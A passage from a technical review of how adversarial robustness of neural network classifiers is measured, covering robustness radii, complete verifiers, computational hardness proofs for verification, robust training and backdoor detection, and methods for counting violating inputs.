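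| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Radii | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 8 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Median radius | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean radius | 2 | 3 |
| Index | 50% | 75% |

The imaginary best defence has radii of 2, 2 and 8, with a mean of 4, which gives the indices in the last row. B ranks well ahead of A on the index, although B fails on two of the three pictures after a change a quarter of the size that A can withstand. So a ranking that needs no ε still depends on a judgement about which budgets matter, and this one gives a lot of weight to the largest. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is strong, and they advise practitioners to look at the part of it that matters for their use.

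A model's index also depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a very robust model lowers every other model's index but doesn't change their order, because they all share one denominator. A stronger attack can even raise a model's index. Under ℓ0, one model's index rose from 59.8% to 63.4% as the number of queries grew from 4,000 to 12,000. The model's own radii can't have increased, so the radii of the imaginary best defence must have shrunk faster.

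Scionis and colleagues propose a shortcut for rejecting new defences. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the developer can drop the candidate, since more searching can only reduce its measured radii. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is less robust. The established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further.

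No summary of the radii can show how many failures lie beyond them. Suppose a second classifier for the two-number input fails only in a tiny diamond centred on (1.1, 0), with corners 0.1 from the centre. Its nearest failure is (1, 0), so its ℓ1 radius is 1, the same as that of the first classifier, which fails when 2u + v ≥ 2. Within an ℓ1 budget of 2, the first classifier fails on one sixth of the points and the second on one in 400. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposes measuring the probability of a failure instead, which would distinguish the two. An attacker who can choose the perturbation can still make either classifier fail with any ℓ1 budget of at least 1.

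### Complete verifiers at several budgets

A complete verifier can bound a radius from below as well as from above, so its results don't depend on the strength of an attack. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured each image's "critical ε", the largest ℓ∞ budget at which the verifier can prove that no failure exists. They tested 12 small MNIST networks, using about 100 training digits and 100 test digits for each.

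Their procedure tests budgets from a list of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, running two queries at a time. If the verifier proves that there is no failure at the larger budget, there is none at the smaller one either, so the program cancels the query at the smaller budget. If the verifier finds a failure at the smaller budget, the program cancels the query at the larger one. Each query has a one-hour limit.

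Suppose the verifier proves a digit safe at 0.003 and finds a failure at 0.005. The recorded critical ε is 0.003, and the true value is at most 0.002 higher. If the queries at 0.005 and 0.007 time out and the verifier first finds a failure at 0.009, the recorded value is still 0.003, but the uncertainty is three times as large. Such gaps occurred in 61 of 2,301 cases, so most of the measurements for these networks are nearly exact.

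For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test supported the hypothesis that the critical values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. With roughly 100 digits per sample, the test could easily miss a modest departure from that shape. If the pattern is real, most images fail at fairly small budgets and a few fail only at much larger ones, so the mean radius is larger than the median, as Liang and colleagues found for ℓ1. The pattern mostly disappeared after adversarial training, so it would be risky to test a robust model at a few budgets and assume a log-normal shape for the rest of its curve.

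Bosman and colleagues also found that a digit with a large critical ε on one network usually had a large one on the others, so fragility depends partly on the image. But different networks tended to put the same digit in different wrong categories.

The method doesn't yet work well on convolutional networks (the usual design for images) trained on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs, because verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

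Faster methods that only prove lower bounds are no substitute. Bosman and colleagues cite Tjeng and colleagues, who computed radii with mixed-integer programming, using the on–off encoding of ReLU networks described earlier. In every case Tjeng's group examined, the smallest change that caused a failure was significantly larger than the lower bound a faster method could certify. *RobustBench* (2020) leaves certified lower bounds out of its leaderboard because they often greatly underestimate robustness.

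That gap suggests that a complete verifier's run time should peak somewhere near the radius. Well below the radius, a quick bound proves that the picture is safe, and well above it, a quick attack finds a failure. Just below the radius, the quick bound is too loose to prove anything and there is no failure to find, so the verifier has to split the problem into many cases. Just above it, failures exist but may be rare, which makes them harder to find.

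The published data are compatible with such a peak but don't establish it. Many of the time-outs in the warmstarting study by Bosman, Liu and colleagues were near the radius, but their solver also struggled at larger budgets. The 61 gaps in the robustness distributions don't help settle the question, because each is defined as the space between the last proof and the first failure and so must lie next to the radius. An interval-halving search also makes most of its queries near the radius, so time-outs would cluster there even if all queries were equally hard. On a list of 200 values 0.002 apart, every query after the third falls within about 0.025 of the answer.

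Tests at fixed budgets also leave the question open. The 2026 verification competition set only one budget for its vision transformers. *FocusBranch* verified a smaller share of cases as the pixel budget rose, but a five-pixel budget may be above the radius for one picture and below it for another. A better experiment would run one verifier at, say, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 times each picture's radius and record how long each run takes. This would be quite easy on small MNIST networks, where most radii are already known to within 0.002.

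### Budgets that change the true label

An accuracy curve that extends to 0% includes budgets large enough to change what some pictures show, and a changed prediction on those pictures isn't a mistake. RobustBench's stated principle is that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the perturbation set. Liang and colleagues correctly object that this would justify many different budgets. The principle rules out budgets that are too large, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.03 to 0.02.

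The human labelling described earlier shows that the upper limit is lower than one might expect. On MNIST, hand-made changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 usually turned one digit into another. Bosman and colleagues searched for critical values on MNIST up to 0.399, a limit they chose so that every digit could be made to fail. At the top of that range, a large radius may only mean that the network's prediction stays the same when the digit itself has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 labels no longer fit the altered images even at the standard budget. The most robust models have the largest radii, so this problem probably affects them most.

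It affects the mean radius too. In the example with three pictures, Model B led only because of a single radius of 8. If any change larger than 3 can alter what a picture shows, an evaluator should count that radius as 3. B's mean then drops to 1.33, below Model A's mean of 2. I think capping the radii is better than integrating the whole curve, but the evaluator again has to choose an ε, this time as the cap.

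A more careful test would set the maximum perturbation budget for each image separately, at the smallest change that makes people see something else. This would require a lot of human labelling.

One reply is that the distance measure is at fault, and that a better one would allow large budgets without changing any labels. The ℓp distances do match human judgement poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel preserves its meaning but can be a very large change in ℓ∞, while a much smaller ℓ∞ change can turn a 3 into a 5. Perceptual distances are meant to match human judgement more closely.

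Perceptual distance hasn't been shown to solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found failures well below the perceptual budget of 0.5, but they didn't ask people to label the resulting images, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a picture changed within that budget still shows the same thing. The distance also depends on a pretrained network such as AlexNet, which adversarial changes can also fool.

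Finding a distance that never lets the label change at a useful budget is likely to be about as hard as building the robust classifier that the evaluator wanted to test. If a distance always placed a picture of a 3 closer to some known 3 than to any known picture of another digit, and did the same for every other digit, anyone could classify digits correctly by looking up the nearest known picture.

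## Proofs about finding one failure or ruling out all of them

An attack can miss a failure, and a complete verifier can run out of time. Better programs may reduce both problems, but if some widely believed conjectures hold, no program can be both fast and correct on every ReLU network. The size of the budget matters in the proofs, though a larger budget doesn't always make the problem harder.

### NP, coNP and completeness

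An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, such as the square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.

The standard example is 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three literals (variables or their negations). The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Such a choice is easy to check but may be hard to find, because 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ choices. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other question in NP. A question with the second property is called NP-hard, whether or not it is in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture called P ≠ NP.

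coNP is the mirror image of NP, because there every "no" has a short proof. "Is this classifier robust on this picture at this budget?" belongs to coNP, since a single failing perturbation proves that the answer is no.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether any input within an ℓ∞ budget changes a ReLU classifier's prediction is also NP-complete, and that proving there is no such input is coNP-complete. They extended the result to other ℓp distances and to attacks that target a particular wrong class. Their proof assumes that every input fits in a fixed number of bits, as image files do.

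The second half of the result implies that some robust classifiers have no short proof of their robustness, unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few researchers believe. Even a verifier with unlimited time would then sometimes produce a proof too long for anyone to check.

Finding a failure isn't much harder than deciding whether one exists. If a program could quickly decide whether any given box of inputs contains a failure, an evaluator could split the range of one colour value in half, ask which half contains a failure, keep that half and repeat. At a budget of 8/255, each colour value has at most 17 levels, so five questions are enough to fix one value and 15,360 are enough for a whole CIFAR-10 picture.

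### A network that encodes a formula

To prove that a question is NP-hard, one shows how to turn any 3-SAT formula into an instance of it. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, does this with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A literal has the value x if it is a plain variable and 1 − x if it is a negated one. If a clause has literal values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ with mean L, its part of the network computes

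$$\frac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max\left(0,\ \ell_j-\tfrac12\right)\ -\ \max\left(0,\ L-\tfrac13\right)$$

The first three ReLUs reward true literals, and the fourth cancels the extra reward when more than one is true. For the clause "a or b or c", three corners of the cube and its centre give these values:

| a, b, c | Reward from three ReLUs | Subtracted by the fourth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
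| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 at any corner and a false one contributes nothing. The network adds up its m clauses to give an output g. If u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false, then

$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m-u^*}{3}$$

An attacker gains nothing from input values strictly between 0 and 1. Rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output, because the gain from moving a variable away from ½ is at least as large as any loss in the clauses that end up false.

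Soltanalian starts from a result that is stronger than the NP-hardness of 3-SAT. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3-SAT formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 60 clauses, the largest output is 20 in the first case and at most 18 in the second. The threshold is halfway between these values, at 19, or 19m/60 for m clauses.

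This becomes a robustness test for a classifier with two categories if the right category always scores 19m/60 and the wrong one scores g. A failing perturbation is an input that pushes g above 19m/60. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even though the network has only one hidden layer, each hidden neuron has at most three inputs, and the weights lie between −1 and 1.

### Where the budget enters

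Soltanalian's theorem covers the whole cube, which is the same as an ℓ∞ budget of ½ around the centre point. The paper doesn't treat smaller budgets, but they follow from a formula in its proof:

$$g(x)=\frac13\sum_i d_i\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\frac m2+\sum_C\min\left\{L_C(x),\tfrac13\right\}$$

Here dᵢ is the number of times variable i occurs, and these counts add up to 3m. With a budget of ε, the first term is at most mε and the last is at most m/3, so

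$$g(x)\le m\left(\varepsilon-\tfrac16\right)$$

With 60 clauses, the bound is 60ε − 10, which is at most the threshold of 19 when ε ≤ 29/60. Up to that budget, this calculation alone proves that no failure exists, whatever the formula. At ε = ½, which is 1/60 larger, deciding whether a failure exists is NP-hard.

The change is in fact immediate. A slightly longer calculation from the same formula gives the exact maximum for any ε between 1/6 and ½:

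$$\max g = (m-u^*)\left(\varepsilon-\tfrac16\right)$$

This exceeds the threshold once ε passes 29/60 if the formula is satisfiable, but never does if every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The problem is therefore easy for budgets up to 29/60 and NP-hard for every larger budget up to ½.

However, no value of ε, including 29/60, separates easy questions from hard ones for all networks. If the threshold is instead 95% of m(ε − 1/6), the same calculation shows that the question is NP-hard at any budget above 1/6. If the network first magnifies its inputs tenfold around the centre, the question becomes hard at a tenth of the budget.

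A second network in Soltanalian's report shows what can happen when the budget keeps growing. It represents a graph, meaning a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Each vertex is an input, and two ReLUs per edge compute the difference between its ends, so the output is

$$g(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}|x_i-x_j|$$

The maximum over the whole cube is the size of the largest cut, which is the most edges that can run between two groups when splitting the vertices into those groups. Finding it is NP-hard. Because the output depends only on differences, an ℓ∞ budget of ε around the centre gives a maximum of 2ε times the size of the largest cut. We now set the threshold at a quarter of the number of edges.

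| Budget ε | Does a failure exist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 | No | Even a cut through every edge would not exceed the threshold |
| Between 1/8 and 1/4 | Depends on the largest cut | An answer at every budget in this range would reveal the largest cut |
| Above 1/4 | Yes | Every graph has a cut through at least half its edges, and one is easy to find |

The search is hard at budgets near the possible values of the robustness radius, where complete verifiers may also have difficulty. Well above the radius, the search becomes easy again. The clause network has no easy range above the radius because its inputs can't move further than ½.

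These networks also show that a question can be hard even when there are a great many failures. In the clause network at ε = ½, every corner that satisfies more than 95% of the clauses is a failure. Suppose a formula with 6,000 variables has a satisfying assignment, and consider the 100 variables that occur least often. Together they occur at most m/20 times, so reversing any subset of them other than all 100 makes fewer than 5% of the clauses false. This gives more than 10³⁰ failing corners, each with a solid region of failures around it. Yet it is NP-hard in general to tell such formulas from those whose networks have no failures. The failing corners guaranteed by this argument are a tiny share of the roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁶ corners in the cube, and there is no obvious way to direct a search towards them.

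### Linear regions

A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off states form a linear region. If the whole perturbation set lies in one region, each wrong category's lead over the right one is a flat function with some gradient a. The largest lead within the budget, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1, is

$$\text{lead at } x\ +\ \varepsilon\,\|a\|_q$$

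where ‖a‖_q is the number by which the earlier radius calculation divided the margin: the gradient's largest entry for ℓ1, its length for ℓ2 and the sum of its entries for ℓ∞, ignoring signs. With the limits of 0 and 1 included, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ cases become linear programs, which computers solve in polynomial time.

A larger set can meet many linear regions. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces. A second layer of ten neurons can divide each of those into at most 56 again, for a total of at most 3,136. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden layer has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) linear regions. They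 also describe an algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer, keeps those with nonzero volume and solves a linear program on each. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the input.

That exponent makes the bound too large to be useful for an image with 3,072 inputs, so it is more useful to count the ReLUs that can change state. If only k ReLUs can do so anywhere in the perturbation set, the set meets at most 2ᵏ regions. The other ReLUs are stable, and a verifier can replace them with fixed linear functions. Enlarging the budget can make stable ReLUs unstable but not the reverse, so the worst-case number of cases either stays the same or grows.

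The number of regions puts an upper limit on the work a verifier may have to do, but it doesn't measure how hard the question is. In the clause network, the boundaries xᵢ = ½ all pass through the centre, so with 100 variables even a tiny budget reaches more than 10³⁰ regions. But up to ε = 1/6, the fourth ReLU of every clause stays on and all the corners of the perturbation set tie for the maximum, so the single formula m(ε − 1/6) gives the answer for all the regions.

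### Few inputs and narrow networks

With the number of inputs d and ℓ fixed, region enumeration takes time polynomial in n, so networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but the power of n still grows with d. At best, an algorithm might confine d to a separate factor, with a running time such as 2ᵈ × n. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about a million steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

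Froese and colleagues show that verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. Even for a network with a single hidden layer, deciding whether the output can be positive is W[1]-hard in that parameter. Theorists regard W[1]-hardness as strong evidence against fixed-parameter tractability, much as they regard NP-hardness as evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm.

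Their proof turns a graph into a network. Each vertex of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can pick a vertex of each colour so that every two of them are joined by an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour. The proof assigns each vertex a whole number, and the network's output has a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour. The output has another spike wherever two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge.

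Suppose the red vertices are 1 and 2, the blue ones are 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The inputs (2, 4) score 3, with one point for each vertex and one for the edge, while the inputs (1, 4) score only 2. The vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a sum of 6 identifies the edge between 2 and 4. With ten colours, the maximum output is 55 if a suitable group exists and at most 54 otherwise.

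This construction needs a wide range of inputs. The vertex spikes extend only 1/8 to each side, so an ℓ∞ budget of 3/8 or less reaches at most one vertex per colour, which leaves a single group to check.

Froese and colleagues use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to assess how good region enumeration is. This conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^o(n) time. Here o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n in the long run, such as √n. If the conjecture is true, no verification algorithm for a fixed number of layers can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Similarly, for a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers. Froese and colleagues therefore call region enumeration "essentially optimal". The proof does not rule out a method with exponent d/10 instead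 of d, which would be an enormous improvement in practice.

If depth is unlimited, the problem stays hard even when the network takes only one number as input. One number can store many choices as its digits, as 273 stores 2, 7 and 3. Froese and colleagues build a network whose early layers extract the digits one at a time and whose later layers use them as separate inputs. Deciding whether such a network's output can be positive is NP-hard.

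Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Their result covers ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation sets because an ℓ∞ ball is a box and their hardness proof works with boxes. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether it will ever reach a given set of outputs.

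### Approximate answers

In the clause network, an evaluator can easily find a perturbation whose loss is close to the maximum, but settling for it doesn't help. If each clause contains three different variables, a random corner satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. With 60 clauses, the average output is therefore 17.5 out of a possible 20, but a failure requires an output above 19. Mądry and colleagues ran into a similar problem with restarts on real pictures.

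The margin loss in this example is g − 19. Its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 otherwise. An algorithm that estimated this maximum within any multiplicative factor, however large, would have to get the sign right and so would decide satisfiability, which is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove more generally that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any factor is hard even with the number of inputs as the parameter, and that region enumeration is again essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

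Allowing tolerance in the output doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the verifier must return yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. The problem is still NP-complete for networks of width six with common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. But δ is part of the input, so this result doesn't rule out a fast method for large tolerances.

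### Harder questions

Some questions about robustness are probably harder still. Robust training asks whether there are parameters for which no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Proposed parameters are not a proof of "yes" that can be checked quickly, because checking them is itself a coNP question. Questions that combine "there is" with "for all" in this way belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and which theorists believe is larger.

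Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training of a ReLU classifier is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input. Their problem includes a rule that says which parameters are valid. Without that rule, setting every weight to zero would solve it, because the network would give every input the same label and be perfectly robust. The theorem therefore shows that robustness is hard to achieve when the classifier must also meet other requirements, not that it is hard on its own.

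A defence that runs when the classifier is in use can reverse the imbalance between attacker and defender. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on each incoming input to test whether the prediction is stable within ε. If that attack is exact, an attacker limited to ε can't succeed, and one with a larger budget faces a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. However, the defender then has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, which is a lot of computation for a defence. Replacing the exact attack with a quick one weakens the guarantee.

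Another question in this class is whether a network has a backdoor. An attacker may have trained the network to give a chosen label whenever a small patch, called a trigger, covers part of the picture. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether any such trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each number in the patch comes from a finite list of values. Under the usual conjectures, an evaluator therefore can't answer this with a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks.

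It is unknown whether the problem is equally hard for triggers with arbitrary real values. Wurm's proof encodes true and false as 1 and 0, but a real-valued trigger can use ½ instead. In Wurm's network, that makes a variable and its negation both count as false, so even the clause "u or not u or u", which is always true, appears false.

Wurm also considers whether every input in a region has a failing perturbation within ε. The proof places this problem in Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems, which only sets an upper limit on its difficulty. It therefore doesn't support Wurm's conclusion that certifying this property is harder than certifying robustness at one input. Wurm acknowledges that nobody has proved the problem Π₂ᵖ-hard.

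One of Wurm's results concerns the problem of deciding whether all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie within a distance δ of one another. If the inputs are a perturbation set and the outputs are wrong predictions, this means deciding whether all the failures are close together. The problem is coNP-complete, as is proving that there are no failures. However, the hardness proof relies on instances with no failures, where the condition holds trivially. Wurm leaves open whether the problem stays hard when at least one failure is known to exist, as is the case when the budget exceeds the radius.

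That gap looks easy to close with one more input, t, which acts as a switch. The network is designed to fail in a tiny area around one known point at t = 0, and otherwise only near t = 1, at inputs that satisfy a formula. All the failures are then close together exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. If this sketch is right, having one failure doesn't make it easier, in the worst case, to decide whether a very different one exists.

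### Noise and trained networks

These networks might be too contrived to matter if the proof depends on weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3. Soltanalian tests this by adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias, then clipping and rounding the noisy values. The probability that this changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, or about 0.03% for 64 clauses.

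The noise doesn't change the answer because the gap between the largest output and the threshold is big enough. The gap is at least m/60, or about 0.0167m, on either side, and the noise can shift the output by about 0.009m on average, even if all the errors push in the same direction. Both the gap and the shift grow in proportion to m as the formula gets larger, so a larger network doesn't need smaller noise.

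Soltanalian also compared two families of networks made of up to 128 equal-sized blocks. When every block contributed to the gap, the noise level at which the answer was guaranteed half the time fell only from 0.00115 with one block to 0.00113 with 128. When only one block contributed, it fell to 0.0000085. So some hard instances are fragile, and the theorem depends on choosing instances that are not fragile.

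Soltanalian concludes that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve all NP problems. An adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and the noise is small compared with the weights. Soltanalian says the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and that fast methods may still exist when few ReLUs can change state or when training produces large margins. The work deserves independent checking because it is a technical report and Soltanalian made substantial use of language-model tools to explore the proof and draft the text. The clause formula is easy to verify by hand, and it matched separate numerical solutions for 18 random formulas.

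The other hardness results are also about the worst case. They describe how running time grows over an infinite family of networks, so an evaluator can't use them to predict how long it will take to evaluate one particular CIFAR-10 classifier. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely training is to produce them. They still suggest that the gap in hardness between attacking and robust training helps explain why researchers keep breaking published defences. That is possible, but many of the defences that Croce and Hein re-tested had originally faced weak attacks, which is a more direct explanation.

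Marro and Lombardi's own experiments show how different trained networks can be from the worst case. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best result from a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the exact robustness radius by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The comparison was limited to networks small enough for exact methods, so it may overstate the attacks' accuracy, and it can't show how close they come on larger networks.

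## Counting, listing and sampling failing perturbations

Counting failures can be hard even when finding one is trivial, because a count has to account for every allowed perturbation.

Suppose a single neuron has four on–off inputs with weights of 3, 5, 8 and 9, and fails when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 15. All the weights are positive, so the strongest attack switches every input on, for a total of 25. Counting the failures requires going through all 16 combinations, six of which exceed 15. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known exact method is always fast when the weights have many digits. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) builds on a proof by Barceló and colleagues that this kind of count is #P-complete even for a single neuron.

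### The class #P

An NP problem is to decide whether at least one short proof of "yes" exists, and the matching #P problem is to count those proofs. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) gives the example of counting the inputs that differ from the original in at most five places and change the classifier's output. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in #P, as the NP-complete problems are in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-complete problem would prove that P = NP, because a count above zero means the answer to the NP problem is yes.

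Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, place a network's inputs on a grid, so that their number is finite, and ask how many grid points violate a requirement on the output. They call the share of such points the violation rate. They prove that computing it is #P-complete, using the network with which Katz and colleagues had shown that finding one violation is NP-complete. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, that network computes

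$$1-\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up its clauses, and an input counts as a violation if the total equals the number of clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)" is false only when b and c are both false, so six of its eight assignments satisfy it, and the network has six violating inputs. A fast counter for networks would therefore also count the satisfying assignments of any 3-SAT formula, which Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

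This one-to-one link depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If they could also be ½, setting every variable to ½ would make the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause would output 1, even in a formula that no assignment satisfies. Marzari and colleagues say that the restriction can be relaxed, but how to do so isn't clear from this network alone. Soltanalian's clause network would work, because it reaches its highest possible output, m/3, only at corners that satisfy every clause.

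Counting inputs is hard even for very narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use networks with a single input and three neurons per layer. They encode a true/false assignment as a base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Counting the encoded assignments for which the network outputs zero is #P-complete. It is an open question whether the result extends to all inputs between 0 and 1. Wurm also lists as open the counting versions of several security questions about networks, including versions whose answer is a proportion instead of a yes or no.

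### An exact counter

Marzari and colleagues' exact counter can use any complete verifier. The counter first runs the verifier on a region of inputs to look for a violation. If there is none, the region adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, the counter runs the verifier again to look for a safe point. If there is none, every point in the region violates the requirement, and the counter adds them all. If the region contains both kinds of point, the counter splits it in half and repeats the procedure on each half.

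Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and its output should never be negative. With a grid step of 0.01 there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which they count 8,951 as violations, or 87.7%. The following splits produce that total:

| Region | Violation found? | Safe point found? | Violations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | yes | yes | split |
| x₁ from 0.50 to 1 | yes | no | 51 × 101 = 5,151 |
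| x₁ from 0 to 0.49 | yes | yes | split |
| x₁ from 0 to 0.49, x₂ from 0.50 to 1 | yes | no | 50 × 51 = 2,550 |
| x₁ from 0 to 0.49, x₂ from 0 to 0.49 | yes | yes | split |
| x₁ from 0.25 to 0.49, x₂ from 0 to 0.49 | yes | no | 25 × 50 = 1,250 |
| x₁ from 0 to 0.24, x₂ from 0 to 0.49 | no | not needed | 0 |

This takes 13 runs of the verifier, compared with one run to find a single violation. This case is also unusually easy because the boundary between safe and violating points follows the edges of the rectangles. With a sloping boundary, such as the line 2u + v = 2 in the earlier two-number example, the counter has to keep splitting rectangles until it reaches individual grid points all along the line. With five inputs and 1,000 steps for each, a boundary can pass near about 10¹² grid points.

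On three small networks with two inputs, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes. On networks with five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Even the two-input runs were probably much slower than checking every point. If they used a grid with three decimal places, as Marzari and colleagues chose for their other tests, the grid had only about a million points, and evaluating such a small network at all of them should take about a second. The counter's splitting method could save time over this only on networks with more inputs, where it timed out.

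### CountingProVe

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose an approximate counter, CountingProVe. It samples violations in the current region and splits the region at their median along one input, so that roughly half the violations fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and discards the other. After s splits the region is small enough for an exact count, and the program scales the result back up:

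$$\text{estimate} = 2^{\,s-\beta}\times(\text{violation rate in the last region})\times(\text{share of the volume kept})$$

Suppose 10 of 100 points are violations, and a split puts five of them among 60 points and five among the other 40. Ignoring β for now, the larger side gives an estimate of 2 × 5/60 × 0.6 = 10%, and the smaller side gives 2 × 5/40 × 0.4 = 10%. If the split put eight violations on the larger side and two on the smaller, the estimates would be 16% and 4%. The average is still 10%, because each violation has a 50% chance of remaining after a split. Dividing the violations unevenly therefore makes the estimate more variable but doesn't bias it.

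Multiplying by 2^(−β) makes the average estimate 2^(−β) times the true rate, so by Markov's inequality a single run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe makes t independent runs and keeps the smallest estimate, which is too high only if every run was too high, so the error probability is at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. To get an upper bound on the violation rate, the program estimates the share of safe points in the same way and subtracts it from 100%. Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval. This is correct for each bound separately, but the guaranteed probability that both bounds hold is only about 98.4%.

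CountingProVe was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The requirement was that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest. On the 34 networks listed as violating this requirement, the exact counter timed out after 24 hours every time. CountingProVe took 242 minutes on average and gave intervals for the violation rate with an average width of 2.83 percentage points. For network 2.7, for example, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%.

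An interval that starts at zero doesn't show whether any violation exists. For network 3.3, CountingProVe gave an interval of 0% to 2.54% after four hours. A verifier proved in 74 seconds that this network has no violations, so it shouldn't have been among the 34.

Plain random sampling estimated the violation rates much faster and more precisely than CountingProVe. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) also estimated the rates from a million random inputs per network, which took about half a second. On network 2.1, 0.75% of the samples were violations, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe took 246 minutes on the same network and gave an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%. For every network tested with both methods, the sampled rate was inside CountingProVe's interval.

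With β = 0.02, CountingProVe is of limited use for very rare violations, which sampling can miss. Its upper bound on the violation rate will rarely be below 1.4%, even for a perfectly safe network, because the factor 2^(−β) lowers the estimate of the safe share to about 98.6%. On five networks that meet a different requirement everywhere, the upper bound was between 2.26% and 2.88%.

### Listing safe regions

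The violation rate doesn't show where the violations are, which a developer needs to know to block dangerous inputs or retrain the network on them. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) split the input space of control policies for games and robots into safe and unsafe regions. They found that failures could be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss. The unsafe regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a list of them made for one version of a network may be wrong for the next.

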